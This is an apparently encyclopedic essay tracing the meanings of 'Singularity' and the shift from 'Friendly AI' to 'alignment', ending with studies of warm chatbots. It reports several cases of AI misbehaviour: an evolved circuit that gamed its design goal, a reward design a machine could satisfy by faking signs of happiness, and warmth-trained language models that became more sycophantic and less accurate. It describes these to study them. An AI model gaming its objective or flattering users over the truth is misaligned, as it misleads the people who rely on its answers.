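For Yudkowsky and his colleagues, the Singularity still meant the arrival of minds greater than human ones, and they wanted people to take its dangers seriously. The programme was much broader. Forbes (2009) described anti-ageing scientists, builders of robotic cars and engineers concerned with morality, who were trying to reach a wider public and "persuade tech savvy venture capitalists to open their wallets". Self-driving cars and anti-ageing drugs fit Kurzweil's picture of technology advancing in every field, but they would not be part of a Singularity in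 Vinge's sense.

A sceptical blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) attended that year's Summit in New York and called Kurzweil its "most revered speaker". Kurzweil spoke last on the first day and ran twenty minutes over, which nobody else had done. He told the audience that replacing parts of the brain with technology was no great matter, since the brain replaces itself all the time. The blogger complained that Kurzweil answered common misconceptions instead of his best critics, though "the audience eats it up". An audience member could easily have concluded that the institute shared Kurzweil's view of the Singularity.

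Singularity University used the word even more loosely. Kurzweil founded it with Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize for private spaceflight, and it opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California. The unaccredited school ran a summer programme for graduates and short courses for executives on what it called exponential technologies, such as AI, biotechnology and robotics. It asked students to plan projects that could help a billion people within ten years.

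Singularity University turned the idea of accelerating change into practical advice that entrepreneurs should plan for some technologies to improve faster than people expect. This advice would be just as useful if machines never surpassed humans, but the Singularity Institute's purpose depended on the possibility that they would. The two organisations still shared the word "Singularity", a famous supporter and much of their audience until 2012, when the university bought the Singularity Summit from the institute.

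## Attempts to sort out the definitions, 2007 to 2016

### Yudkowsky's three schools

As conferences and companies took up the word "Singularity", a few writers tried to separate its meanings. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing distinct ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted them into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder one.

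| School | Core claim | Bold claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict a mind more intelligent than their own, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable |
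| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs quickly to superintelligence |

Yudkowsky thought the core claims support one another but the bold claims "tend to contradict each other". In a talk reported by Reason (2007), he added that the schools don't imply or require each other. The core claims do fit together well, because if technology is speeding up, people will learn to improve intelligence sooner, and better minds could then speed up technology further.

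His example of a contradiction was someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to make predictions about 2099. Making any prediction about that period contradicts the bold event-horizon claim. Extending Moore's law also contradicts the bold intelligence-explosion claim, because progress should stop following the old trend once machines do the research.

A forecaster could avoid the conflict between the curve and the horizon by using a curve to date the first superhuman machine and forecasting nothing after it. The conflict between the curve and the explosion is harder to avoid. Sullivan said in 1998 that computers had long helped to design computers, and a defender of the curve could argue from this that the trend already includes the feedback. But the curve would then continue unchanged only if replacing the human designers with machines made no difference, which the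 explosion school denies.

Yudkowsky did not discuss the remaining pair, but those claims also conflict. If the bold event-horizon claim is true, no one can predict what superhuman minds will do, including whether they will build still better ones.

That claim is also the weakest of the three. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To know where it would move, he argued, you would have to play as well as it did. But a poor player who can't predict any of its moves can confidently predict that it will win. The example therefore supports only Vinge's milder position, that people may foresee general features of the future without following the thinking behind it.

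Yudkowsky's schools are better for classifying claims than people. He listed Vinge only under the event horizon, although Vinge's 1993 paper also relied on Good's loop. He rejected the Extropian FAQ's definition of the Singularity as the time of fastest progress because it came with no argument about why that time would matter. It is fair to expect such an argument from a theory, but a definition doesn't need one. For example, "the year in which world population peaks" identifies a year even if nothing else follows from it.

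### Sandberg's catalogue

Two years later the list had grown to nine. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found these meanings in use:

- accelerating change
- technology that improves itself
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
- a shift to a new form of organization, such as a global superorganism
- a crisis brought on by growing complexity
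- the point where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down
- infinite progress in finite time

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that few people, if any, considered infinite progress plausible. Yet because of the word "singularity", critics had assumed that everyone meant infinite progress, and had dismissed the whole subject as physically impossible. He also noted that a singularity could be local or global, and could happen on timescales ranging from computer time to historical time. Even Vinge's 1993 essay used several of the meanings.

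Sandberg then collected mathematical models of growth. Most do not produce a finite-time singularity.

| Model | Growth | Finite-time singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve at a steady rate and overtake people, who do not improve | Straight line | No |
| Knowledge, if there are only so many facts to discover | S-curve | No |
| An economy that reinvests all its output | Exponential | No |
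| Hanson's history of the world economy | A series of exponentials, each much faster than the last | No |
| Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns | Exponential of an exponential | No |
| Kremer's model, in which more people invent more and inventions support more people | Hyperbolic | Yes |
| Solomonoff's model of AI research | Hyperbolic | Yes |
| Cities that become more productive per person as they grow | Faster than exponential | Yes, unless resources run out |

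Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, proposed his model in 1985. It starts when machines reach roughly human ability and money can buy machine researchers, who join a fixed number of human ones. The larger this combined community, the faster the price of computing falls, and the more machine researchers the same money buys. If computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, and spending is at first enough to add the equivalent of the whole human community each year, the formula reaches infinity in under five years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes about 21 years, which is far less than a hundred times as long.

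A small change in the growth rate can turn one kind of model into the other. Suppose a quantity X starts at 1 and its proportional growth rate is 1 + log X. Then X = exp(e^t − 1), which is finite at every time t. If the growth rate is 1 + (log X)² instead, X = exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. At t = 1 the second quantity is still smaller than the first, at 4.7 compared with 5.6. At t = 1.5 it is about 1.3 million, compared with 32. No one could distinguish the two laws using a realistic set of historical data before the second one diverges.

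Modellers therefore often choose between them on other grounds. Sandberg described two economists who rejected any equation that gave infinite knowledge in finite time, and so concluded that only exponential growth was possible. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil likewise settled on an exponential of an exponential, partly because infinite information seemed unlikely. Sandberg objected that a model can describe the present accurately and fail only near its singularity, as theories of gravity do. This is a good reason not to reject a model just because it contains an infinity, but it doesn't support the date the model gives for the singularity, since the model is least reliable near that point.

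Growth can also be dramatic without a singularity. In Hanson's account, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in the age of hunting, every 909 years in the age of farming and every 6.3 years in the industrial age. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days.

Sandberg concluded most firmly that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth, and that minds that can be copied, such as AI systems, probably would do so. But he found a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. The models mostly described economies, populations and computers, not minds that redesign themselves.

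### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The most careful statement of the case for an intelligence explosion came from Chalmers in 2010. He wrote AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is short:

1. There will be AI before long.
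2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a person or machine from using an ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial.

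He argued that there will be AI because the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't extendible either, because a more accurate simulation would not be more intelligent. But programmers can usually improve a program, and he expected the same of machine learning.

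The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop. Good had left out an assumption that Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the one before, as in Walsh's example, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. He answered that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in design, since Turing helped to invent the computer and an average person did not. The example is suggestive but weak, because Turing also had training and colleagues that an average person lacked.

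The argument does not require infinite speed. If each of the 49 generations took a year, the whole process would take 49 years and every quantity would stay finite. Chalmers called the runaway acceleration in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay a "speed explosion" and treated it as a separate process that could occur without an intelligence explosion.

The argument also does not require unpredictability. None of its premises is about what people can foresee, and its conclusion is a prediction. Chalmers suggested that people might predict more if they build machines that value scientific progress and those machines give their successors the same value. People could then expect a good deal of scientific progress.

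He also showed that the argument works without a single measure of intelligence. It needs only a self-improving ability, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. The link may be strong for science and weak for wisdom, so an explosion in programming ability could leave much else unchanged.

Chalmers distinguished a loose sense of "singularity" (ever faster change with unpredictable results), a strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and Good's intelligence explosion, which he called perhaps the "core sense". He used the core sense throughout. This made his argument clear, but other people had not necessarily meant the same thing. Kurzweil's definition in particular is much closer to the loose sense.

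### Speed, intelligence and the choice of scale

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter examined the difference between speed and intelligence more closely. He imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If its owners run the minds and their world a thousand times faster, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world appears to slow down. Outside observers see speed explode until they can no longer follow events, even though no mind has become better at solving any problem.

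If instead only the minds run faster, and not their surroundings, they have more time to think between events and should make better decisions, as far as the available information allows. A chess program with twice the computing time can search further ahead and usually plays better. Hutter concluded that it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence, which Chalmers had treated as independent in his argument.

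Hutter also asked whether intelligence has a maximum. It does in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where a perfect player never loses and more thought adds nothing. Chess also has a perfect strategy, though finding it would take an enormous amount of computation. For the real world, Hutter used a measure that averages an agent's success over every possible environment, with more weight on simpler ones. Scores run from 0 to 1, so intelligence on this scale can't be infinite. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Hutter thought the maximum was probably still far above human intelligence.

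An infinity can also result from the choice of scale. Suppose that a chess program's skill, where 1 is perfect play, rises steadily and reaches 1 after a year. If the program is instead rated at 1/(1 − skill), its rating becomes infinite at the end of the year, though its play is the same on either scale. Hutter defined "singularity" as infinite change in finite time, so he had to allow that this was a mathematical singularity, but he added that it was probably not a real intelligence explosion.

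Walsh raised the opposite problem in 2016. He wrote that many believers argued only for exponential growth, which is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. He called this a "quibble", and it is, because it concerns the name. Machine intelligence that doubled every year would be extraordinary whatever mathematicians called it. Walsh apparently agreed, since he went on to define the technological singularity as the point where a machine that can redesign itself starts to improve exponentially.

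His main objections were about whether that would happen. One was that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. Speech recognition had improved greatly by 2016, but people, not the systems themselves, had slowly improved the learning algorithms behind it. This objection directly challenges the proportionality thesis, but it does not rule out superhuman machines. Walsh expected those within 30 or 40 years, even if people had to program much of them "painfully" themselves, so *The Singularity May Never Be Near* predicts the Singularity as Vinge defined it.

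### A formula with three parts

Others looked for what all the definitions had in common. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, described the technological singularity as "an event or phase" that would radically change civilization before the middle of the century. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded after almost a decade of research that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century shared three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

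Kurzweil easily passes the test of acceleration. He also expected superintelligence, though his definition does not mention it. Whether he passes the test of discontinuity depends on what "discontinuity" means. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, used the word for a turning point in history, for a level at which intelligence tests stop meaning anything, and for an event horizon beyond which people cannot foresee events. Kurzweil certainly predicted a turning point, but he thought people could foresee the outline of what lies beyond the horizon, and his curve has no break.

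Von Neumann's usage fits less well, because the sentence in Ulam's memoir that Eden called von Neumann's "canonical definition" contains only acceleration and discontinuity. Eden explained in a footnote that the 2012 definition left out superintelligence because it seemed to be implied. Ulam's sentence does not imply it, since the sentence would be just as true if nuclear weapons or control of the climate ended the familiar way of life.

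The shorter version is still in use. *Against the singularity hypothesis* adopted the 2012 chapter's definition, in which accelerating growth in some quantity leads to a discontinuity in human history. A sudden enough industrial revolution would fit that definition but not the 2016 formula.

A Singularity does not require acceleration either. In the first model in Sandberg's table, machines improve at a constant rate, pass human ability and keep improving. Vinge would have called that a Singularity, because superhuman minds would exist.

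The formula is more useful for showing where people disagree. Eden applied it to the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the next step will matter more than earlier ones in the history of the universe. Eden acknowledged that the formula leaves a large ambiguity, because the superintelligence could be either a machine that threatens humanity or a population of enhanced people who have overcome disease and ageing.

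### Banning the word

People can stop using a disputed word for a while instead of looking for its right definition. *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) begins with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the trunk is always between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. Once people know this, they can only argue about the meaning of "go round".

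Most cases are less obvious, so Chalmers proposed a test:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a statement without it that the two sides still disagree about, and that was part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute is at least partly about the world. If there is none, it is probably verbal.

The exception is a word so basic that people cannot state their disagreement without it, and "good" may be one. "Singularity" is not, because everyone who used it explained it in other terms. The result of the test also depends on who is arguing, because the same sentence can lead to a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another.

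Vinge expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil expected it in 2045. Here are their main differences with the word removed.

| Question | Vinge | Kurzweil | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will machines match or surpass people? | 2005 to 2030 | 2029 | Little |
| How long will the world then take to change completely? | Perhaps days | About fifteen years | A real disagreement |
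| Can people foresee life afterwards? | Some general features | In outline | Mostly emphasis |
| Will the minds of that time be human? | Mostly not | Yes | Unclear until "human" is banned too |

The gap of at least fifteen years between Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates therefore comes largely from their different uses of "Singularity". Vinge was dating the arrival of superhuman minds, while Kurzweil was dating the end of a long expansion that would begin at about the same time. They do disagree about speed, which matters in practice because people can pass laws and correct mistakes in fifteen years but not in a few days.

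To address the question about humanity, both men would also have to give up the word "human". They would then be left with the question Kurzweil raised in 2001, whether people alive today would become these largely artificial minds or be replaced by them. This is a substantial philosophical question, and no definition of the Singularity will answer it.

Without the word "singularity", Walsh and Chalmers would still disagree about whether more intelligent machines will be proportionately better at designing their successors.

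Even a purely verbal dispute can have consequences. Chalmers pointed out that much may depend on whether an act counts as "torture", because people react to the word. The same could be true of an announcement that the Singularity has begun.

### How a word can keep its referent

Someone might object that this attention to definitions is a mistake, because people often learn more about a thing while still talking about the same thing. They used the word "water" for thousands of years before chemists found that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and the word referred to the same liquid throughout. In the 1970s, philosophers such as Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how this works. Speakers attach a word to something, and later speakers use it for whatever the earlier ones were talking about, even if the description of it changes completely. On this view, Vinge and Kurzweil might have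 had different theories of one event.

Nobody can point to a future event the way they can point to water, but a description can sometimes identify it. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unseen planet must be pulling Uranus off its expected path. Observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He was wrong about the size of its orbit, but he had still been talking about Neptune, because his description picked out one real object that was pulling on Uranus.

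The defence fails if nothing fits the description. In 1859 Le Verrier explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, and astronomers searched for a planet they called Vulcan. No such planet existed, so the name referred to nothing. Einstein's theory of gravity later accounted for the orbit. "The Singularity" will also refer to nothing if progress levels off before any of the predicted changes.

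It also fails if later speakers attach the word to something else, as Kurzweil did. Vinge used it for the arrival of the first superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil expected machines to match people by 2029 but dated the Singularity to 2045, so he was using the word for a different stage of history. The Extropian FAQ had openly done the same.

In a third kind of failure, several things fit the word about equally well, and its past use doesn't settle which one it means. *Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism* describes such a case. It finds that the two sides of a debate about the word "conscious" differ only over how to make an indeterminate term precise, and it recommends that they stop looking for arguments to settle the matter. "The Singularity" may be indeterminate in the same way when people use it without choosing a definition.

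Whether the vagueness causes trouble depends partly on what happens. If superhuman machines, a jump in economic growth and a complete change in human life all arrive within a year or two, people could reasonably say that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had foreseen the same event and got some details wrong. If those changes arrive decades apart, or only one ever happens, the name will not refer to any single event.

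## Friendly AI gives way to alignment, and what the phrase has meant since, 2012 to 2026

### A new name for the institute

The Singularity Institute gave up the word "Singularity" as part of a sale. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit and the institute's brand and web domain. The university planned to expand the conference around the subjects it already taught, such as AI, energy, medicine and entrepreneurship. In the press release, Muehlhauser, the institute's director, said the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000. The institute would change its name to avoid confusion with the university.

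On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) said it had chosen a general name because researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had warned that an organisation's activities can change. The new name also suited a shift towards technical research. MIRI said its mission had not changed, and none of its stated reasons concerned whether a Singularity would happen.

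The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* said that most of the money from the sale would go into a fund for a "Friendly AI team". It also described a week in November when Yudkowsky, Christiano and two others worked on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Hibbard, whose design Yudkowsky had called "invariably fatal" in 2003, won the institute's $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour and became a research associate. MIRI went on using the term "Friendly AI" for almost two more years.

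### Who first called it alignment

In 1976 the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt had already used "alignment" for the fit between what people do and what their culture expects. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* describes this as the same sense as in AI, but reports finding no sign that Yudkowsky took it from Stokes and Hewitt. A reader added that Dungeons & Dragons took "alignment" from an older war game, where it meant the side a creature would fight for, Law or Chaos.

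The earliest known use of "value alignment" for machines and their users is in *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002). The paper starts from a standard problem in economics, in which someone delegates work to an agent whose values differ from their own. A machine agent may also lack the user's understanding of the task, because it can perceive and do only a few things. Shapiro and Schachter argued that people can always create the conditions for trusting such an agent. The paper had little influence, with 18 citations according to *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*, an online discussion from the early 2020s.

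"Alignment" became a name for the whole problem in late 2014. That November, Stuart Russell, whose textbook had discussed Friendly AI in 2009, wrote in an online essay that researchers should build intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and called this the value alignment problem. He gave a mathematical reason for concern. If a machine's objective includes only some of the things people care about, the machine will often push the others to extremes. For example, if a program divides a factory's budget between production and ventilation but its objective counts only production, it will spend nothing on ventilation, even if the owner would much prefer to spend 5% on it.

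MIRI changed its wording at about the same time. In *When was the term "AI alignment" coined*, a MIRI staff member reported that drafts of its research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November. The staff member also recalled that Russell had suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly as a name for the field. But another participant, who asked Russell about it at an event, reported that he denied coining it.

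Both reports could be true. Russell may have passed on a phrase he had heard elsewhere, or his denial may have concerned "AI alignment", which was MIRI's variant of his "value alignment". Shapiro and Schachter have the earliest known use in print. Russell and MIRI made "alignment" the name of a field, but it is unclear who suggested it first.

Russell later preferred other names, including "provably beneficial AI" and "the control problem". According to the chronology in *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*, the word "alignment" spread mainly through MIRI and its readers. Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015 and Christiano in 2016. A newsletter and a web forum used it in their names in 2018, and OpenAI soon had an alignment team.

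### Reasons given and reasons guessed

MIRI's reasons for dropping "Friendly AI" are known mainly from what its staff wrote years later. They recalled that "Friendly" made the problem sound as if it were only about giving a machine good values. MIRI wanted a more neutral word that covered everything needed to make a powerful AI safe and point it at a chosen task. Neither MIRI nor Russell liked "the control problem", the name Bostrom had used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. MIRI also avoided "value alignment" because it thought learning human values was only part of the work. These memories are not entirely reliable. Nate Soares skimmed a colleague's long account of the story and said it did not quite match his own recollection.

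Outsiders have offered other explanations. The commenter who prompted the Language Log post said that Yudkowsky switched because the technical meaning of "friendly" was too far from the ordinary one and confused people. Warnings on the LessWrong wiki show that the confusion was real, but the commenter was guessing at the motive. Another reader suggested in 2014 that the term "goal alignment" would appeal to businesses. A company with a self-modifying trading program would want proof that the program would keep trying to make money, whatever the company thought about the fate of humanity. This may help explain why the new word spread, but it isn't evidence of why MIRI chose it.

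### The 2014 agenda

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the new vocabulary to the public on 23 December. In the agenda itself, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, set out three challenges:

1. How can people create an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it?
2. How can they formally specify beneficial goals?
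3. How can they ensure that the agent helps its programmers to improve its design, given that the first version will contain mistakes?

Yudkowsky had long been concerned with all three. The last is essentially the problem of correcting a flawed goal, which he raised on the Extropians' list in 2000. Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This meaning is almost the same as the reliable-design sense of "Friendly AI".

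Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the first challenge with an experiment from 2002. A program that imitated evolution was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but the circuit it produced used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The program could not have found this design in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. They concluded that testing would not be enough for a machine more inventive than its testers, and that a theory of why the machine could be trusted should come first.

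Soares and Fallenstein compared their field to computer chess before 1950. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could search the tree of possible moves. A complete search is impossible in practice, but his idea helped programmers understand what a practical chess program was approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence, but companies built the language models of the 2020s without one.

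The agenda also called for designs that were "alignable in the first place", meaning that they would reliably pursue whatever goals they were given. Such designs would pursue harmful goals just as reliably. In MIRI's next agenda, from 2016, "aligned" was short for aligned with the interests of the operators, a narrower group than humanity.

### Aligned with whom?

Russell's version of alignment also concerned particular people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper he co-wrote, defined value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded for achieving what the human wants, but at first only the human knows what that is. Suppose that, given what the robot knows, its owner is 60% likely to want coffee and 40% likely to want tea. The right drink earns 10 points, the wrong one earns nothing, and asking first loses 1 point. Making coffee earns 6 points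 on average and asking earns 9, so the robot asks. If coffee were 95% likely, making it would earn 9.5 points on average, so the robot would make coffee without asking.

Like Yudkowsky's car-painting AI, the robot treats its goal as something it still has to learn about. An essay on Edge, a website for essays by scientists, stresses that a robot watching its owner make coffee learns how to help the owner get what the owner wants, rather than learning to want coffee for itself.

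In 2018 Christiano gave a narrower definition, now often called intent alignment, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability. An AI that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them is still aligned if the operator prefers oranges. It could even build a dangerous AI by mistake and remain aligned.

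"Friendly AI" had referred to a kind of machine, which people judged by its effects on humanity. Christiano uses "aligned" to describe a machine's relation to an operator. As with "loyal", the description is incomplete until someone says whom the machine is aligned with.

One case shows where the terms differ. Suppose a man asks an AI to help him poison a city's water supply, and the AI understands him and does its best to help. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes saying that this AI has "aimability", because it does what its developer or user intends, good or bad. It calls the choice of good goals "goalcraft". In the Stanford lecture *Value Alignment*, Hu (2026) first considered AI that serves its user's intentions, preferences or interests. Hu then pointed out that this leaves out everyone else, and so added another interpretation, in which an AI is aligned if it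 does what is morally right.

| Definition | The AI that helps the poisoner |
|---|---|
| Friendly AI (Yudkowsky, 2001): benefits humans and does not harm them | Not Friendly |
| Aligned (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014): reliably pursues beneficial goals | Not aligned |
| Aligned with an operator (Christiano, 2018): tries to do what the operator wants | Aligned with the poisoner |
| Aimable: does what its developer or user intends | Aimable |
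| Aligned with morality (Hu, 2026): does what is morally right | Not aligned |

If the AI refuses, it is not aligned with the man in Christiano's sense, but it may well be aligned with the company that trained it to refuse. "Aligned" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says with whom. "Friendly AI" avoided this ambiguity because it always meant friendly to humanity, but it did not specify what was good for humanity when people disagreed.

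Christiano did not think that a machine's good intentions would guarantee a good future. He wanted a name for one urgent problem so that people could discuss it separately from others, such as working out what is right. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that if people heard alignment was the urgent problem, they might neglect whatever the definition left out, such as protecting human values from manipulation by other AIs. Christiano agreed that a definition should not be used to rank research. But he thought that defining alignment as everything needed to get good outcomes from advanced AI was far too broad, because it would include work on making AI more capable if that improved the outcome.

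By Chalmers's test, this dispute is mostly verbal. Both sides accept that an AI could faithfully serve a poisoner and that this would be terrible, though they still disagree about which problems deserve the most work. The choice of word may also affect who joins the field. MIRI's staff worried that if "alignment" meant only doing what an operator wants, idealistic young people would think the field existed to make AI useful to the powerful.

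### Yudkowsky's gloss

Yudkowsky eventually explained "Friendly AI" in terms of alignment. In *Friendly AI*, he calls it "an old term" for an advanced AI "successfully aligned with some idealized version of humane values", such as extrapolated volition. He adds that the term now mildly suggests an AI that largely governs itself and can work out for itself which long-term results are desirable, because he first had that scenario in mind.

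On this account, a Friendly AI is only one kind of aligned AI. An AI that carries out a single limited task exactly as its operators intend could be aligned without being Friendly. It need not be UnFriendly either, since Yudkowsky's examples of things that are neither include a rock and a machine that considers only short-term objectives. MIRI's staff recalled that by the time they changed terms, they no longer considered extrapolated volition a realistic aim for the first powerful AI. They hoped to build a more limited machine first, and "Friendly AI" would have been a misleading name for it.

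The phrase persisted on web pages that people seldom update. Edge's short biography of Eliezer S. Yudkowsky still describes him as mainly concerned with "developing a Friendly AI".

### Friendship and mutual respect

Philosophers and engineers outside MIRI kept using the phrase, usually in other senses. In a 2021 article called "Friendly AI", Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson asked how AI systems should behave towards the individuals who use them. They drew on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that judges conduct by the character it expresses and develops. They thought near-future machines could not be real friends, because friendship has to be mutual, but could imitate parts of friendship, such as empathy and helpfulness. They called this imitation "as-if friendship".

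Fröding and Peterson's main worry was that people who get used to ordering around a submissive machine may pick up bad habits. They therefore proposed "virtue alignment", which takes into account how a machine affects its users' characters. Yudkowsky had wanted an AI that would be safe even if it became superintelligent, whatever its manner, whereas Fröding and Peterson were concerned mainly with the manner of weaker machines. The two ideas have little in common except that neither requires the machine to feel anything.

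*Towards Friendly AI* (Sun, Li and colleagues, December 2024), a review, credits Yudkowsky with the concept but finds the existing definitions scattered and one-sided. It stretches the phrase much further, redefining Friendly AI as an initiative to create systems that put human safety and well-being first and also foster "mutual respect, understanding, and trust" between humans and AI.

 They counted four existing areas of research as ways to put it into practice:

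- explainable AI, which helps users see how a system reached a decision
- privacy protection, which limits the data a system can reach
- fairness, which aims to find and reduce bias against groups of people
- affective computing, which detects and responds to users' emotions

All four are useful, but a system could do well on each and still not be Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. A superintelligence might explain its plans clearly, keep everyone's secrets, treat all groups alike and read every face correctly while it used up the resources people need to live. The call for mutual respect also assumes that people ought to respect an AI, which Yudkowsky's definition did not require.

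### Warm chatbots

Most people who now call an AI friendly mean that it has a pleasant manner. The University of Oxford used the phrase this way in an April 2026 headline, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, where "Friendly" is capitalized only because it is the first word.

The headline referred to experiments at the Oxford Internet Institute. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defined a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs "lead users to infer positive intent". Friendliness in Yudkowsky's sense depends on what an AI does, regardless of what users infer about it.

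The training data came from real conversations between people and chatbots. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports 1,617 conversations with 3,667 pairs of messages. The team had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer style without changing its content, then trained five language models on the results. They compared each model with its original version on tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. They used 500 questions from each test except the one on conspiracy theories, which has only 125.

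The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The team also added remarks to the questions, such as a statement of the user's feelings or a mistaken belief ("I think the answer is London").

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
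| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, and the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) repeats it. Every average in the table is below 13, so the upper part of that range can apply only to particular models and kinds of question.

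The team tested several other explanations. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length still left an average effect of 6.99 points. In the most informative test, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

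*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) objects that the losses may come from training on a different kind of data, and calls for a comparison with models trained on the same data in a neutral tone. The results from the cold models address part of this objection, because those models were trained on the same conversations. But a direct, concise style may itself improve accuracy. If training in any style lowered accuracy by 4 points and a cold style raised it by 4, the cold models would show no loss, and warmth would account for only about 3.4 of the 7.4 points. The experiments are good evidence that a warm style makes these models less accurate than a cold one, but weaker evidence about how much of the loss is due to warmth. All five models date from 2024, so the effect may be different in current ones.

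One likely cause is that people reward agreement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* reports that users often give higher ratings to answers that match their own views, so training on those ratings can make a model less truthful. It also describes a study in which 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Training on such ratings has a mild form of the problem with Hibbard's 2001 design, in which a machine that learned from signs of human happiness could succeed by producing those signs without making people happy.

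### Maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He doubted that people could keep control of machines much more intelligent than themselves. The best example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, who cares about the baby and responds to its cries.

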